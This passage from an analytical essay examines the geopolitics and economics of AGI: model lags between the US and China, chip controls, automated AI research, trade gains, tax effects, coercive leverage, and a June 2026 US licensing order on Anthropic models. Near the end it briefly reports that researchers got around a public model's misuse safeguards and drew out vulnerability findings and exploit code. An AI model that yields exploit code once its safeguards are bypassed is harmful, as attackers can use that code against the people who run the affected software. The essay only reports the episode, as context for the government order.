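The gap between closed and open-weight models was smaller. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found for Epoch AI that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. The estimate in October 2025 had been three months. By 2026, comparing open with closed models was nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because Chinese developers made the best open models. In Epoch's data for that spring, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 outscored a preview of Alibaba's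 closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. But Kimi's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so its lag could be anywhere from zero to eight months or more.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. A country without the leader's AI would instead want to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may make open models look slightly closer than they were.

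Stanford's index, by contrast, found that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The index also shows the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch's data show no Chinese model ever in the lead.

Part of the difference is that a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. The eight points between open and closed models in Epoch's index were only about 5% of the top score, but they represented several months of progress. Months are also the better unit for judging dependence, because a country that has lost access to a model needs to know how long it must wait for another.

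| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best closed and open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Business Today, on Stanford's index | Best American and Chinese models | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Microsoft, as quoted by the Council of Economic Advisers | United States and Israel, ranked seventh | 2025 | 11 months |

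Microsoft's figure is now largely out of date, because the frontier has advanced a long way since 2025 and Israel may not have kept up. The gap with China may also have widened, since Ahmed warned in 2026 that the lag might reach nine months.

All these comparisons omit unreleased models. Anthropic's three unreleased models suggest that the American lead was larger than it looked, unless Chinese companies were holding back equally good ones. Unreleased models matter more than released ones in judging who will reach AGI first, but less in judging dependence, because a foreign hospital can't come to rely on a model it can't use.

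### What chip controls have slowed

The United States leads by much more in compute. Segal estimates that it had 75% of AI-chip performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, but these figures are rough because researchers can count only the clusters they know about. The American share could also become concentrated in very few companies. The chip analyst Dylan Patel forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dylan Patel*, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI would hold most of the world's usable compute by 2028, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

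Anthropic's computing costs came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The Next Web puts a whole year's private investment in Chinese AI at $12.4 billion, though that excludes state money.

Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions evidently didn't keep China more than about a year behind in AI models. They may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have come with all the chips they wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money. Smuggling and Washington's decision to allow some sales make the effect even harder to measure.

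Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with better methods. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and it scored 147 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and scored 145 with about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. The figure for Grok is speculative, and Moonshot had the advantage of coming second. But the two models scored almost the same despite the large gap in training compute, which suggests it would be hard to preserve a lead in models with chip controls alone.

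Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 support the same conclusion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to extra compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, could perform that many operations in roughly two months. South Korea has agreed to buy more than 260,000 newer Nvidia chips, so at least one middle power should soon have the hardware for such a training run. It would still lack the knowledge to use that hardware as well as Anthropic does.

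*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. A reply there pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's very best models having used more. Kaplan himself still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The final training run is only part of the cost of a model, since researchers first have to try many ideas that fail.

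Chip controls are therefore probably better at stopping a follower from finding the next method, or from running a model for a whole economy, than at stopping it from copying the model. China might match an American AGI within a year and still have to ration its use. As algorithms become more important, the leader also has to keep them secret, which is harder than keeping track of data centres because one person can give an algorithm away by explaining it to a competitor.

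### Could automated research stretch a lead of months?

Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread to other countries even after AGI. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AGI would be most valuable when combined with them. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, where it might teach German workers to turn a car plant into a robot factory. The robots would be built in Germany, and German engineers could take them apart. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose enormous revenue and might lose customers to China.

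Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks this argument ignores speed, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If the United States led and AI made its research 100 times faster, foreign engineers might still need six months to understand a new American product. In that time, the United States would make as much progress as it used to make in 50 years, and the product would be obsolete before anyone could copy it.

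Kokotajlo also expects secrets to become easier to keep. Thousands of employees at AI companies now know something worth stealing. If AI did all the research, no human would need to know the important details, and a foreign government couldn't plant a spy among the researchers. He thinks the leader could prevent leaks from its AIs far more easily than from an entire industry of people, and that its superior AI would also defend it against hackers.

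Davidson replied that copying would speed up too, because a follower would have its own AI and it should be easier to design a product with the original to study than to invent it. Kokotajlo answered that the follower's AI would be months out of date, when months would make an enormous difference. Davidson largely accepted this for the most extreme case. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly.

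Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what would happen next. Davidson thinks AI software might approach its limits while factories still take years to build, which would give others time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects robots and factories to multiply so quickly that the leader would already have most of the world's useful output by then. Their disagreement, like the whole argument about explosive growth, depends partly on how fast machines can build machines.

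One weakness in Kokotajlo's case for secrecy is that if an AI did all the research, its parameters would contain much of the know-how now scattered among thousands of people. Anyone who stole the parameters could run the same AI researcher, provided they had enough chips. Fewer people would be able to leak something, but a single leak could end the lead. His argument also depends on how much compute each country has. He first imagined Israel six months ahead, then conceded that the United States, with more than ten times Israel's compute, would probably catch up quickly.

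By late 2026 there was some evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

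METR's estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the findings harder to check, but they show that companies can already keep important facts about AI research from outsiders.

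A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's progress sped up once, roughly doubling in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason. Anthropic's also doubled once, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been late in getting the full benefit of the same method. If that is right, a major advance took about a year to have its full effect at a rich competitor in the same city, and China's average lag of seven months looks short by comparison.

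The other new evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks two years of ordinary human research may simply have produced results at once. Broad measures of capability show no similar acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. The sevenfold figure therefore does not show that AI as a whole is advancing seven times as fast.

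Commentators drew different conclusions from METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that better models clearly did more of the research than he had expected, but he still thought it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments would cap the acceleration at several times today's pace.

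Even a doubling of research speed would matter if only the leader had it. Suppose a follower starts seven months behind, with both countries' research moving at the same speed. If the leader then doubles its speed and the follower doesn't, the gap after a year is 19 months of work at the follower's pace. If the follower speeds up too, which is likely as long as it has good models of its own, the gap grows much less. METR studied one American company, so its findings don't show whether DeepSeek or Moonshot was speeding up just as much.

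The evidence so far suggests that the first country to build AGI would have between a few months and a little over a year before a rival had something similar. I would not rely on this pattern if AI took over most AI research, because a lead of the same length might then mean a very large difference in ability. A lasting lead would probably require fast automated research, unusually good secrecy and a continuing advantage in compute. The advantage in compute already exists, but the other two are uncertain.

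### Having AGI and using it

A country can have an excellent model and hardly use it. In Jeffrey Ding's theory, how widely a technology is used across the economy is decisive for national power, and Segal reports that the middle powers hope such use will matter at least as much as innovation. They may well be right about wealth, since a model adds nothing to output until people use it. Whether other countries become dependent, however, depends mainly on how the two lags compare.

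Suppose German insurers need three years to rebuild their claims departments around a new American model, and an open-weight model of the same quality appears after seven months. By the time the insurers had come to rely on the American model, they would have had an alternative for more than two years. Switching would take some money and patience, but the American government would have little leverage over them. Slow adoption has probably protected other countries in this way so far, because their offices mostly rely on abilities that several suppliers can provide.

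AGI could reverse this order, so that firms come to depend on it before a good substitute appears. If it could reorganise an insurer in three months by itself, and a substitute took two years to appear, the insurer would have no good alternative for 21 months. The same might happen each time the insurer adopted a new generation. Firms that have to match competitors using the best available model, or banks that have to fend off attackers using it, would become dependent sooner than firms that just need letters answered.

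The delay in getting an adequate model therefore matters more for dependence than the delay in adopting it, but only once adoption takes less time than getting the model. The country must also be able to run the model at scale. In 2025, all the countries outside the United States and China together had only about a tenth of the AI-chip performance that researchers could count, so many of them could obtain a substitute for AGI long before they had enough chips to use it across their economies.

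## Who would gain when the leader sells AGI abroad?

Countries without enough chips to run AGI across their economies would have to rent it, most likely from companies in the leading country. Both sides should gain from this trade, since otherwise one would refuse it. How they divide the gain depends mainly on how many suppliers compete and what the customers own that machines can't cheaply replace.

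### Trading with a country that is better at everything

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse than its partner at producing everything. It only needs a comparative advantage, which means it can make something by giving up less of other goods than its partner would. Suppose a worker in a rich country can make 12 shirts or write 6 reports in a day, and a worker in a poor country can make 4 shirts or write 1 report. To write a report, the rich country gives up 2 shirts and the poor country gives up 4. If they trade one report for 3 shirts, the rich country gets 3 shirts for work that would have produced 2, and the poor country gets a report for 3 shirts instead of 4. The rich country is still richer, because at that rate a day's work earns 18 shirts there and 4 in the poor country.

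AGI could make workers abroad poorer even if they still gain from trade. Ricardo compared trade with no trade, so his argument doesn't show that they would be as well off as before. Suppose a worker in a poor country sews four shirts a day and sells them for $2 each, earning $8. The leader then builds robots that can sew a shirt for 25 cents, including whatever the same machinery could have earned elsewhere. The price of a shirt falls to 25 cents, and she earns $1 a day. She may still do better by selling shirts than by refusing to trade, but she is worse off than before unless the things she buys have become much cheaper too. Phones and medicines might, but food might not because growing it also takes land.

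*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares such workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that there will be enough jobs or that they will pay enough to live on.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what this would mean for a whole economy, assuming that AGI can also do physical work and that computing power keeps growing. If machines did some essential tasks and people did the rest, the human tasks would soon hold back the whole economy, so machines end up doing some of every essential task. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods, and its costs then set the price the small country gets.

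In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, with one kind of worker, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + C × H)

In this model, each worker earns what it would cost to replace them with a machine, which equals the output that the necessary computing power would add. As the economy's computing power grows and the number of workers doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Most compute is in the United States.

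Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise they could set up a separate economy without it. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since the two economies would have to compete for these resources. It also applies only to workers' total earnings, so the shirt makers could still earn less.

### What a factory would pay

Suppose a German factory's yearly output is worth $100 without AGI and $180 with it, and supplying the AGI costs $10. The AGI adds $80 of value, which leaves $70 after costs for the supplier and the factory to divide. A monopolist could charge almost $80, because the factory would still be slightly better off buying. If several equally good suppliers competed, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $10.

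An inferior substitute would also limit the frontier supplier's price. Suppose the factory could run an open-weight model for $10 and raise its output to $150. The factory would keep $140, so the frontier supplier would have to charge a price that left it with slightly more than that.

| Who supplies AGI | Price | Supplier's profit | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $79 | $69 | $1 |
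| One company, with an open-weight model available | $39 | $29 | $41 |
| Several equally good companies | About $10 | About $0 | About $70 |

In a Forethought article, Davidson uses this reasoning to argue that German manufacturers might profit from an American AGI that taught their workers to build robots. A single American company could take most of the gain, but if several competed, the manufacturers might keep most of it.

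The AI market looked competitive in the mid-2020s, but it might not stay that way. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading model makers, but also economies of scale that may eventually concentrate the market. Deutscher (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*, reports an operating loss at Anthropic, which was evidently not yet earning a monopolist's profits. The loss is weak evidence about prices, though, because a company can also lose money by investing heavily in its next model.

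Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect AI to favour monopoly. An AI system is expensive to create and very cheap to copy, so one company can serve a huge market, and the data it gathers help it stay ahead. They warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that the leaders may become "superstar countries" that collect all the profits from AI. They point out that a government has little reason to break up a monopoly that earns its money abroad. They suggest that developing countries set up a joint competition authority, since many have economies smaller than the companies they would regulate.

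The leader's government could also capture the gain itself. If it charged a $60 levy on each foreign sale, the price would be about $70 even with perfect competition among its companies. Washington's demand for 25% of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China was a small step in this direction.

The factory might not keep its $70 for long. If every factory in the world used AGI, competition would push prices down and pass much of the gain to customers. The rest would go to the factory's owners, who might not be German. Foreign investors already hold about half the shares in Germany's largest listed companies.

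Davidson leaves open whether American companies could capture most of the gains from production abroad and gradually buy up the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion. At $1 trillion a year, this would take 400 years even if the stock never grew. But a monopolist would earn about $76 trillion a year if the factory's numbers applied to the whole world economy, which produces about $110 trillion a year. It could then pay for all the capital in little more than five years, though sellers would raise their prices well before then. Competing suppliers would earn almost nothing beyond their costs, so the answer here also depends largely on whether suppliers compete.

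Other governments could also block the purchases. Germany tightened its rules on foreign takeovers in 2017, after the Chinese company Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka. A government can even nationalise what foreigners have bought, as Argentina did with its British-owned railways.

Davidson also leaves open whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy new technology. If they could, German factories might make advanced robots for years without German engineers learning how to design them.

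A leader that charged more for AGI would keep more of the gain but have less influence over its customers, because they would lose less by giving AGI up. Suppose AGI is worth $80 to a factory that can return to its old methods. The factory would lose only $1 by giving up AGI priced at $79, but $70 if the price were $10.

### What other countries could still sell

If AGI arrived without capable robots, thinking would become cheap, and the factories, mines and manual labour needed to make use of it would become more valuable. Better robots would erode the value of all three, but at very different speeds.

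Manual labour is the most exposed, though low wages would protect it for a while. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes a hypothetical robot that costs $50,000 a year and does one worker's job. Replacing a worker with the robot would save money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, but would lose $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The robot's price would have to fall by 96% to match the Malawian worker's cost. Until then she keeps her job, but her employer doesn't get the extra output that robots bring elsewhere.

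A factory is valuable partly because building another takes years. If robots could build one in weeks, an existing factory would be worth little more than the cost of a new one. Germany's industrial advantage might therefore be temporary, but Davidson thinks it could carry over into the next stage. If the first generation of robots is built mostly outside the United States, those robots will build the next generation there too.

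Robots can't make more land or copper ore, and they would need a great deal of metal and electricity. Coefficient Giving expects stronger demand for minerals, energy and tourism. Some buyers would still want Ethiopian coffee even if a machine could make something that tasted the same. However, a country with minerals in the ground doesn't necessarily own the mines. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but Chinese companies own many of its largest mines.

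AI might also reduce the demand for natural resources. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, rich countries combine their skilled labour, L, with imported resources, N, to produce world output:

Y = L^γ × N^(1 − γ)

The exporters receive a share 1 − γ of world output, and AI that economises on resources raises γ. Suppose L is 2, N is 1 and γ rises from 0.8 to 0.9. World output rises by about 7%, but the exporters' income falls by nearly half because their share of output halves. The winners gain enough to compensate the exporters, but no government can tax winners in one country to pay losers in another. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the effects to differ by resource, with oil exporters faring very differently from rare-earth exporters.

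### Whether poorer countries would fall further behind

The IMF economists Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled a rich and a poor region that both get access to better machines. Income per person is initially 15 times as high in the rich region, and "robots", which include AI software, earn 4% of income there. The productivity of robots then doubles in both regions. In most versions of the model, the poor region falls further behind even though nobody withholds the technology from it.

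The main reason is that high wages make robots worth buying. In the model, the two regions' use of robots is related to their wages like this:

(robots per worker, rich ÷ poor) = (wages, rich ÷ poor)^σ

Here σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region as in the poor one and σ is 1, the rich region uses ten times as many robots per worker, and both regions gain equally when robots improve. If σ is 3, the rich region uses a thousand times as many, so it gains much more. Its income per person eventually rises by 39%, or by 23% if robots replace only unskilled workers, while the poor region gains less.

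Investment abroad makes the poor region's transition harder. Savers there lend to the rich region, where robots yield higher returns, so local firms have less capital and GDP falls for a time. In the long run, though, interest from these loans lets the poor region consume more than it produces. If its government stops capital from leaving, the region avoids most of the slump but also loses almost all of this benefit.

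In a version of the model with two goods, the poor region specialises in the one that needs more unskilled labour, as poor countries often do with clothing. Robots lower the price of that export, and if they replace unskilled workers easily enough, the lower price reduces the region's income even in the long run.

These results depend on robots being good substitutes for labour. Alonso and colleagues compared wages with the number of factory robots in 43 countries and found a pattern consistent with σ between roughly 1.5 and 3, though they did not try to estimate it rigorously. They also note that if machines replaced skilled workers instead, export prices would move in the poor region's favour. AGI without robots would be much closer to that case, because it would make legal work and programming cheaper before tailoring. Poorer countries might therefore do fairly well from AGI at first and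 worse once robots became cheap.

Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion about countries that export goods made with cheap labour. When machines take over part of the work, such a country's export income can fall outright. Later investment may raise wages again, but it might not if land or raw materials are scarce. They also think these countries may no longer be able to grow rich as South Korea did, by starting with simple manufactured exports and moving up to complex ones. They see China as an exception because its economy has already moved beyond cheap labour.

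Coefficient Giving's study estimates much larger losses because it assumes explosive growth and robots that can do most physical work. In its scenario, rich economies and China take 15 years to automate fully, and their growth rises to 18% a year. Other low- and middle-income countries, with 5.4 billion people, follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in these countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The total shortfall, discounted at 4% a year, is about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion.

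The fivefold gap follows almost directly from the assumed delay and growth rate, since ten years of growth at nearly 18% is roughly a fivefold increase. A five-year delay would give a gap of a little over twofold. The ten-year figure is a judgement based on earlier technologies. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. The study also derives the delay from costs. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

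The study compares two futures and doesn't predict that poor countries will become poorer than they are now. Its author expects automation to benefit everyone enormously in the end. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought even this was too optimistic, because many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies and AGI could automate the low-wage exports that others used to catch up. The author accepts that assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic, and that the main conclusion matters much less if machines can't do physical work, since poorer countries could then specialise in it.

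Two other IMF papers suggest that selling AI cheaply to poor countries wouldn't be enough to close their income gap with rich ones. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI widens income gaps between countries, and that better preparation and access narrow them without closing them. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) argues that countries below a certain level of skills gain less from access alone. AGI might lower that level by doing the skilled work itself. For example, it could run a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough engineers, but the plant would still need reliable electricity.

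*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a worse possibility. Colonial powers needed labour and resources from poorer regions, but an economy run by AGI might need neither. Poorer countries would then be excluded more than dependent, because a country with nothing to sell couldn't afford to build its hospitals and tax offices around the leader's AGI.

### Where the profits and taxes would go

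A country can benefit from AGI and still lose tax revenue. Suppose Germany taxes profits at 30% and the United States at 21%, close to the actual rates. If AI suppliers compete, the German factory gains $70 and Germany collects $21 of it. If an American company is the only supplier, the factory gains $1 and Germany collects 30 cents, while the United States collects about $14.50 from the supplier. Value-added tax wouldn't make up the difference, because businesses can usually reclaim the VAT they pay on what they buy.

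Consumers' gains are even harder to tax. A Kenyan patient who pays 10 cents for an AI diagnosis instead of $20 for a doctor's visit is $19.90 better off. But the Kenyan government can't tax that saving, and it loses the income tax on the doctor's fee. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise complain that large digital companies shrink the local tax base by taking business from local firms, while international rules make it hard to tax those companies' profits.

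The leader's government wouldn't necessarily collect the missing revenue either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company as a Delaware corporation with a San Francisco address, but American technology companies have long booked much of their European profit in Ireland. AI could make this easier. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) argues that production that needs little labour can move more easily, so a country that taxes AI may drive it elsewhere.

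Customers can't move so easily, so the countries where they live can tax their use of AGI. If Germany taxed the factory's use at $10, a monopolist already charging almost $80 would have to lower its price by $10 to keep the sale. Germany would recover part of the monopoly profit at no cost to the factory. Competing suppliers have no profit to give up, so the factory would pay the tax itself. The tax would therefore work best where a monopoly had left the country with the least gain from AGI, provided that the supplier or its government didn't retaliate. Canada's abandoned tax on digital services shows that retaliation is a real risk.

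Korinek and Stiglitz would divide each multinational's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. They warn that a formula based only on sales might disadvantage developing countries, whose people have less money to spend. They also discuss a global minimum tax on companies. More than 130 countries agreed on a rate of 15% later in 2021, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the tax's main provisions.

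Even in the leading country, most people might see little of the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that without redistribution the gains would probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres. But some of those owners could be foreign. Norway's state fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A country that owned part of the supplier would get back some of what it paid for AGI, much as the poor region in Alonso and colleagues' model earns interest on the rich region's robots. Norway can afford such a stake because it has saved its oil money for decades, but Malawi has no comparable savings.

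## Could the leader use this reliance to force concessions?

Competition between suppliers would let foreign customers keep most of the gain from AGI, but they would then lose more if the supply stopped. The claim that the leader would control other countries depends on whether its government could use the threat of a cutoff to win political concessions. Economists can roughly estimate how much such a threat is worth, and in June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of an AI model.

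### What the power to stop trade is worth

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) drew heavily on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought nearly three-fifths of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Germany often paid above the world price, so Bulgarian farmers would have found it very hard to replace as a customer. Hirschman argued that the more a country would lose if trade stopped, including the pain of adjusting, the more power its partner has over it. He added that people who live off such trade will press their government to stay friendly with the partner. Banks and hospitals that couldn't work without foreign AGI might do the same.

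A customer that loses access to foreign AI can end up worse off than it was before adopting it. Suppose a German factory earns $100 a year, then adopts foreign AI for $10 a year and earns $170 after paying for it. Over the next few years, it lets its planners go and scraps their software. If the supplier then cut it off, the factory would earn only $60 a year until it rebuilt its old methods. The threat of a cutoff therefore puts $110 a year at stake, although the AI added only $70. The other $40 is income the factory could earn without AI before it gave up its planners and software.

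The owners may still have been right to adopt the AI. Leaving political demands aside, they gain on average from adopting it unless the chance of losing it for a whole year exceeds about 64%. A profitable decision for the factory can therefore give a foreign government a lot of leverage.

### Blocking and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Much of the world's money and data passes through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can deny others access to it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

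The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, both to monitor payments and to cut off foreign banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to search SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, which American politicians had pressed for.

AI could make the panopticon effect stronger, because people tell a model what they are trying to do. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A 2018 American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies store abroad. There is no public evidence that Washington has read foreign governments' prompts, but a trade ministry would be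 unwise to draft its negotiating position with an American model.

AI models look like rather weak chokepoints. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the concentration of suppliers across the layers of the AI industry, using an index that sums the squares of their percentage shares. A layer with only one supplier scores 10,000. The use of frontier models scored about 1,150, roughly the score for nine suppliers with equal shares. Advanced chip packaging scored 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000.

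However, the score for models treats each company as a separate supplier, and a government that can direct all its companies can make them act as one. If American companies had 80% of a market and Chinese companies the rest, an index by country would be 6,800, however many companies there were. So the market could be competitive enough to keep prices low and still offer little protection against a political threat.

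### How much could the leader demand?

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned Hirschman's idea into a formal model. Their "hegemon" is a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships, which is narrower than hegemony as the power to set the world's rules. It has no legal authority over foreigners, so they obey only if refusing would cost them more. Let V be what a foreign firm or government earns with access to the hegemon's goods, W what it earns without them, and C the cost of doing what the hegemon asks. In a simplified version of the model, it complies if V − C is at least W, so the most the hegemon can demand is:

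C = V − W

For the factory, V is $170 and W is $60, so the limit is $110. The hegemon can take this as money, by raising the price of the AI from $10 to almost $120, or as a change of policy, such as a promise to stop buying Chinese parts. If it demands both, together they can't cost the factory more than $110.

Threats work better in combination. Suppose the factory could earn $140 by falling back on an open-weight model, but could run that model only on American chips in a local data centre. It could also use American models running in the United States, without needing chips of its own.

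| What the leader withholds | What the factory falls back on | Its earnings | The most it would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models only | An open-weight model on American chips | $140 | $30 |
| Chips only | American models run in the United States | $170 | $0 |
| Models and chips | What remains of its old methods | $60 | $110 |

Losing both American models and American chips would hurt a country far more than the sum of the two separate losses, because each is the fallback for the other. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American hardware abroad helps Chinese models spread. An American threat to withhold only models would push customers towards those Chinese models, so Washington would have to threaten to withhold chips as well. But chips already delivered would keep working for some years, unless an American company ran the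 data centre and could shut it down.

A government can use a country's reliance on it in one area to force concessions in an unrelated one. The United States has told European banks to stop financing trade between Iran and third countries, although that trade was legal in Europe. The banks complied because they did not want to lose their American business. A government with leverage in both finance and AI could threaten a country's banks if the country had little need for AI, or its access to AI if its banks were strong.

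Clayton and his co-authors distinguish how much a demand harms the target from how much it benefits the hegemon. When the United States pressed European firms to drop Huawei's equipment, it also made that equipment less attractive elsewhere, because communications networks are more useful when more people use the same technology. A leader in AGI might similarly ask foreign firms to stop using a rival's models. Each firm might agree because the inconvenience was small, but together they would deprive the rival of customers and money, leaving everyone with a worse alternative to the leader's models.

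The leader has a reason to threaten companies instead of governments. In a study of whom a hegemon should coerce, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that threatening firms lets the hegemon exploit the gap between what compliance costs a firm and what it is worth to the hegemon. Threatening a government gives up some of that advantage, but the government may be able to direct firms that the hegemon can't reach.

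Power also rises very steeply as a country approaches complete control of an input. The same economists show this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). They assume a standard production function in which firms combine goods from several suppliers. If suppliers with a share s of spending disappear, the cost of getting the same use from the remaining goods is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

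σ measures how easily one supplier's goods can replace another's. If σ is 3, losing suppliers with 85% of the market makes the input about 2.6 times as expensive, and losing suppliers with 95% makes it about 4.5 times as expensive. Going from 85% to 95% therefore raises the price more than losing the first 85% does. A second supplier with a tenth of the market might be enough for a medium-sized country to resist a threat, provided that the supplier could expand.

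Clayton and his co-authors estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries use, and that finance is an important source of American power. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. It isn't clear that American control of today's AI models is anywhere near the level at which a larger share brings much more power. American AGI with no close rival would reach that level, at least until another country caught up.

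### The cut-off of June 2026

Until the American order, Anthropic was giving more foreigners access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws. About 50 organisations had been using a preview version since April to repair important programs through Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that gained access.

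A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted users. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of these safeguards and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The American government learned of the researchers' report.

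On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, his stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

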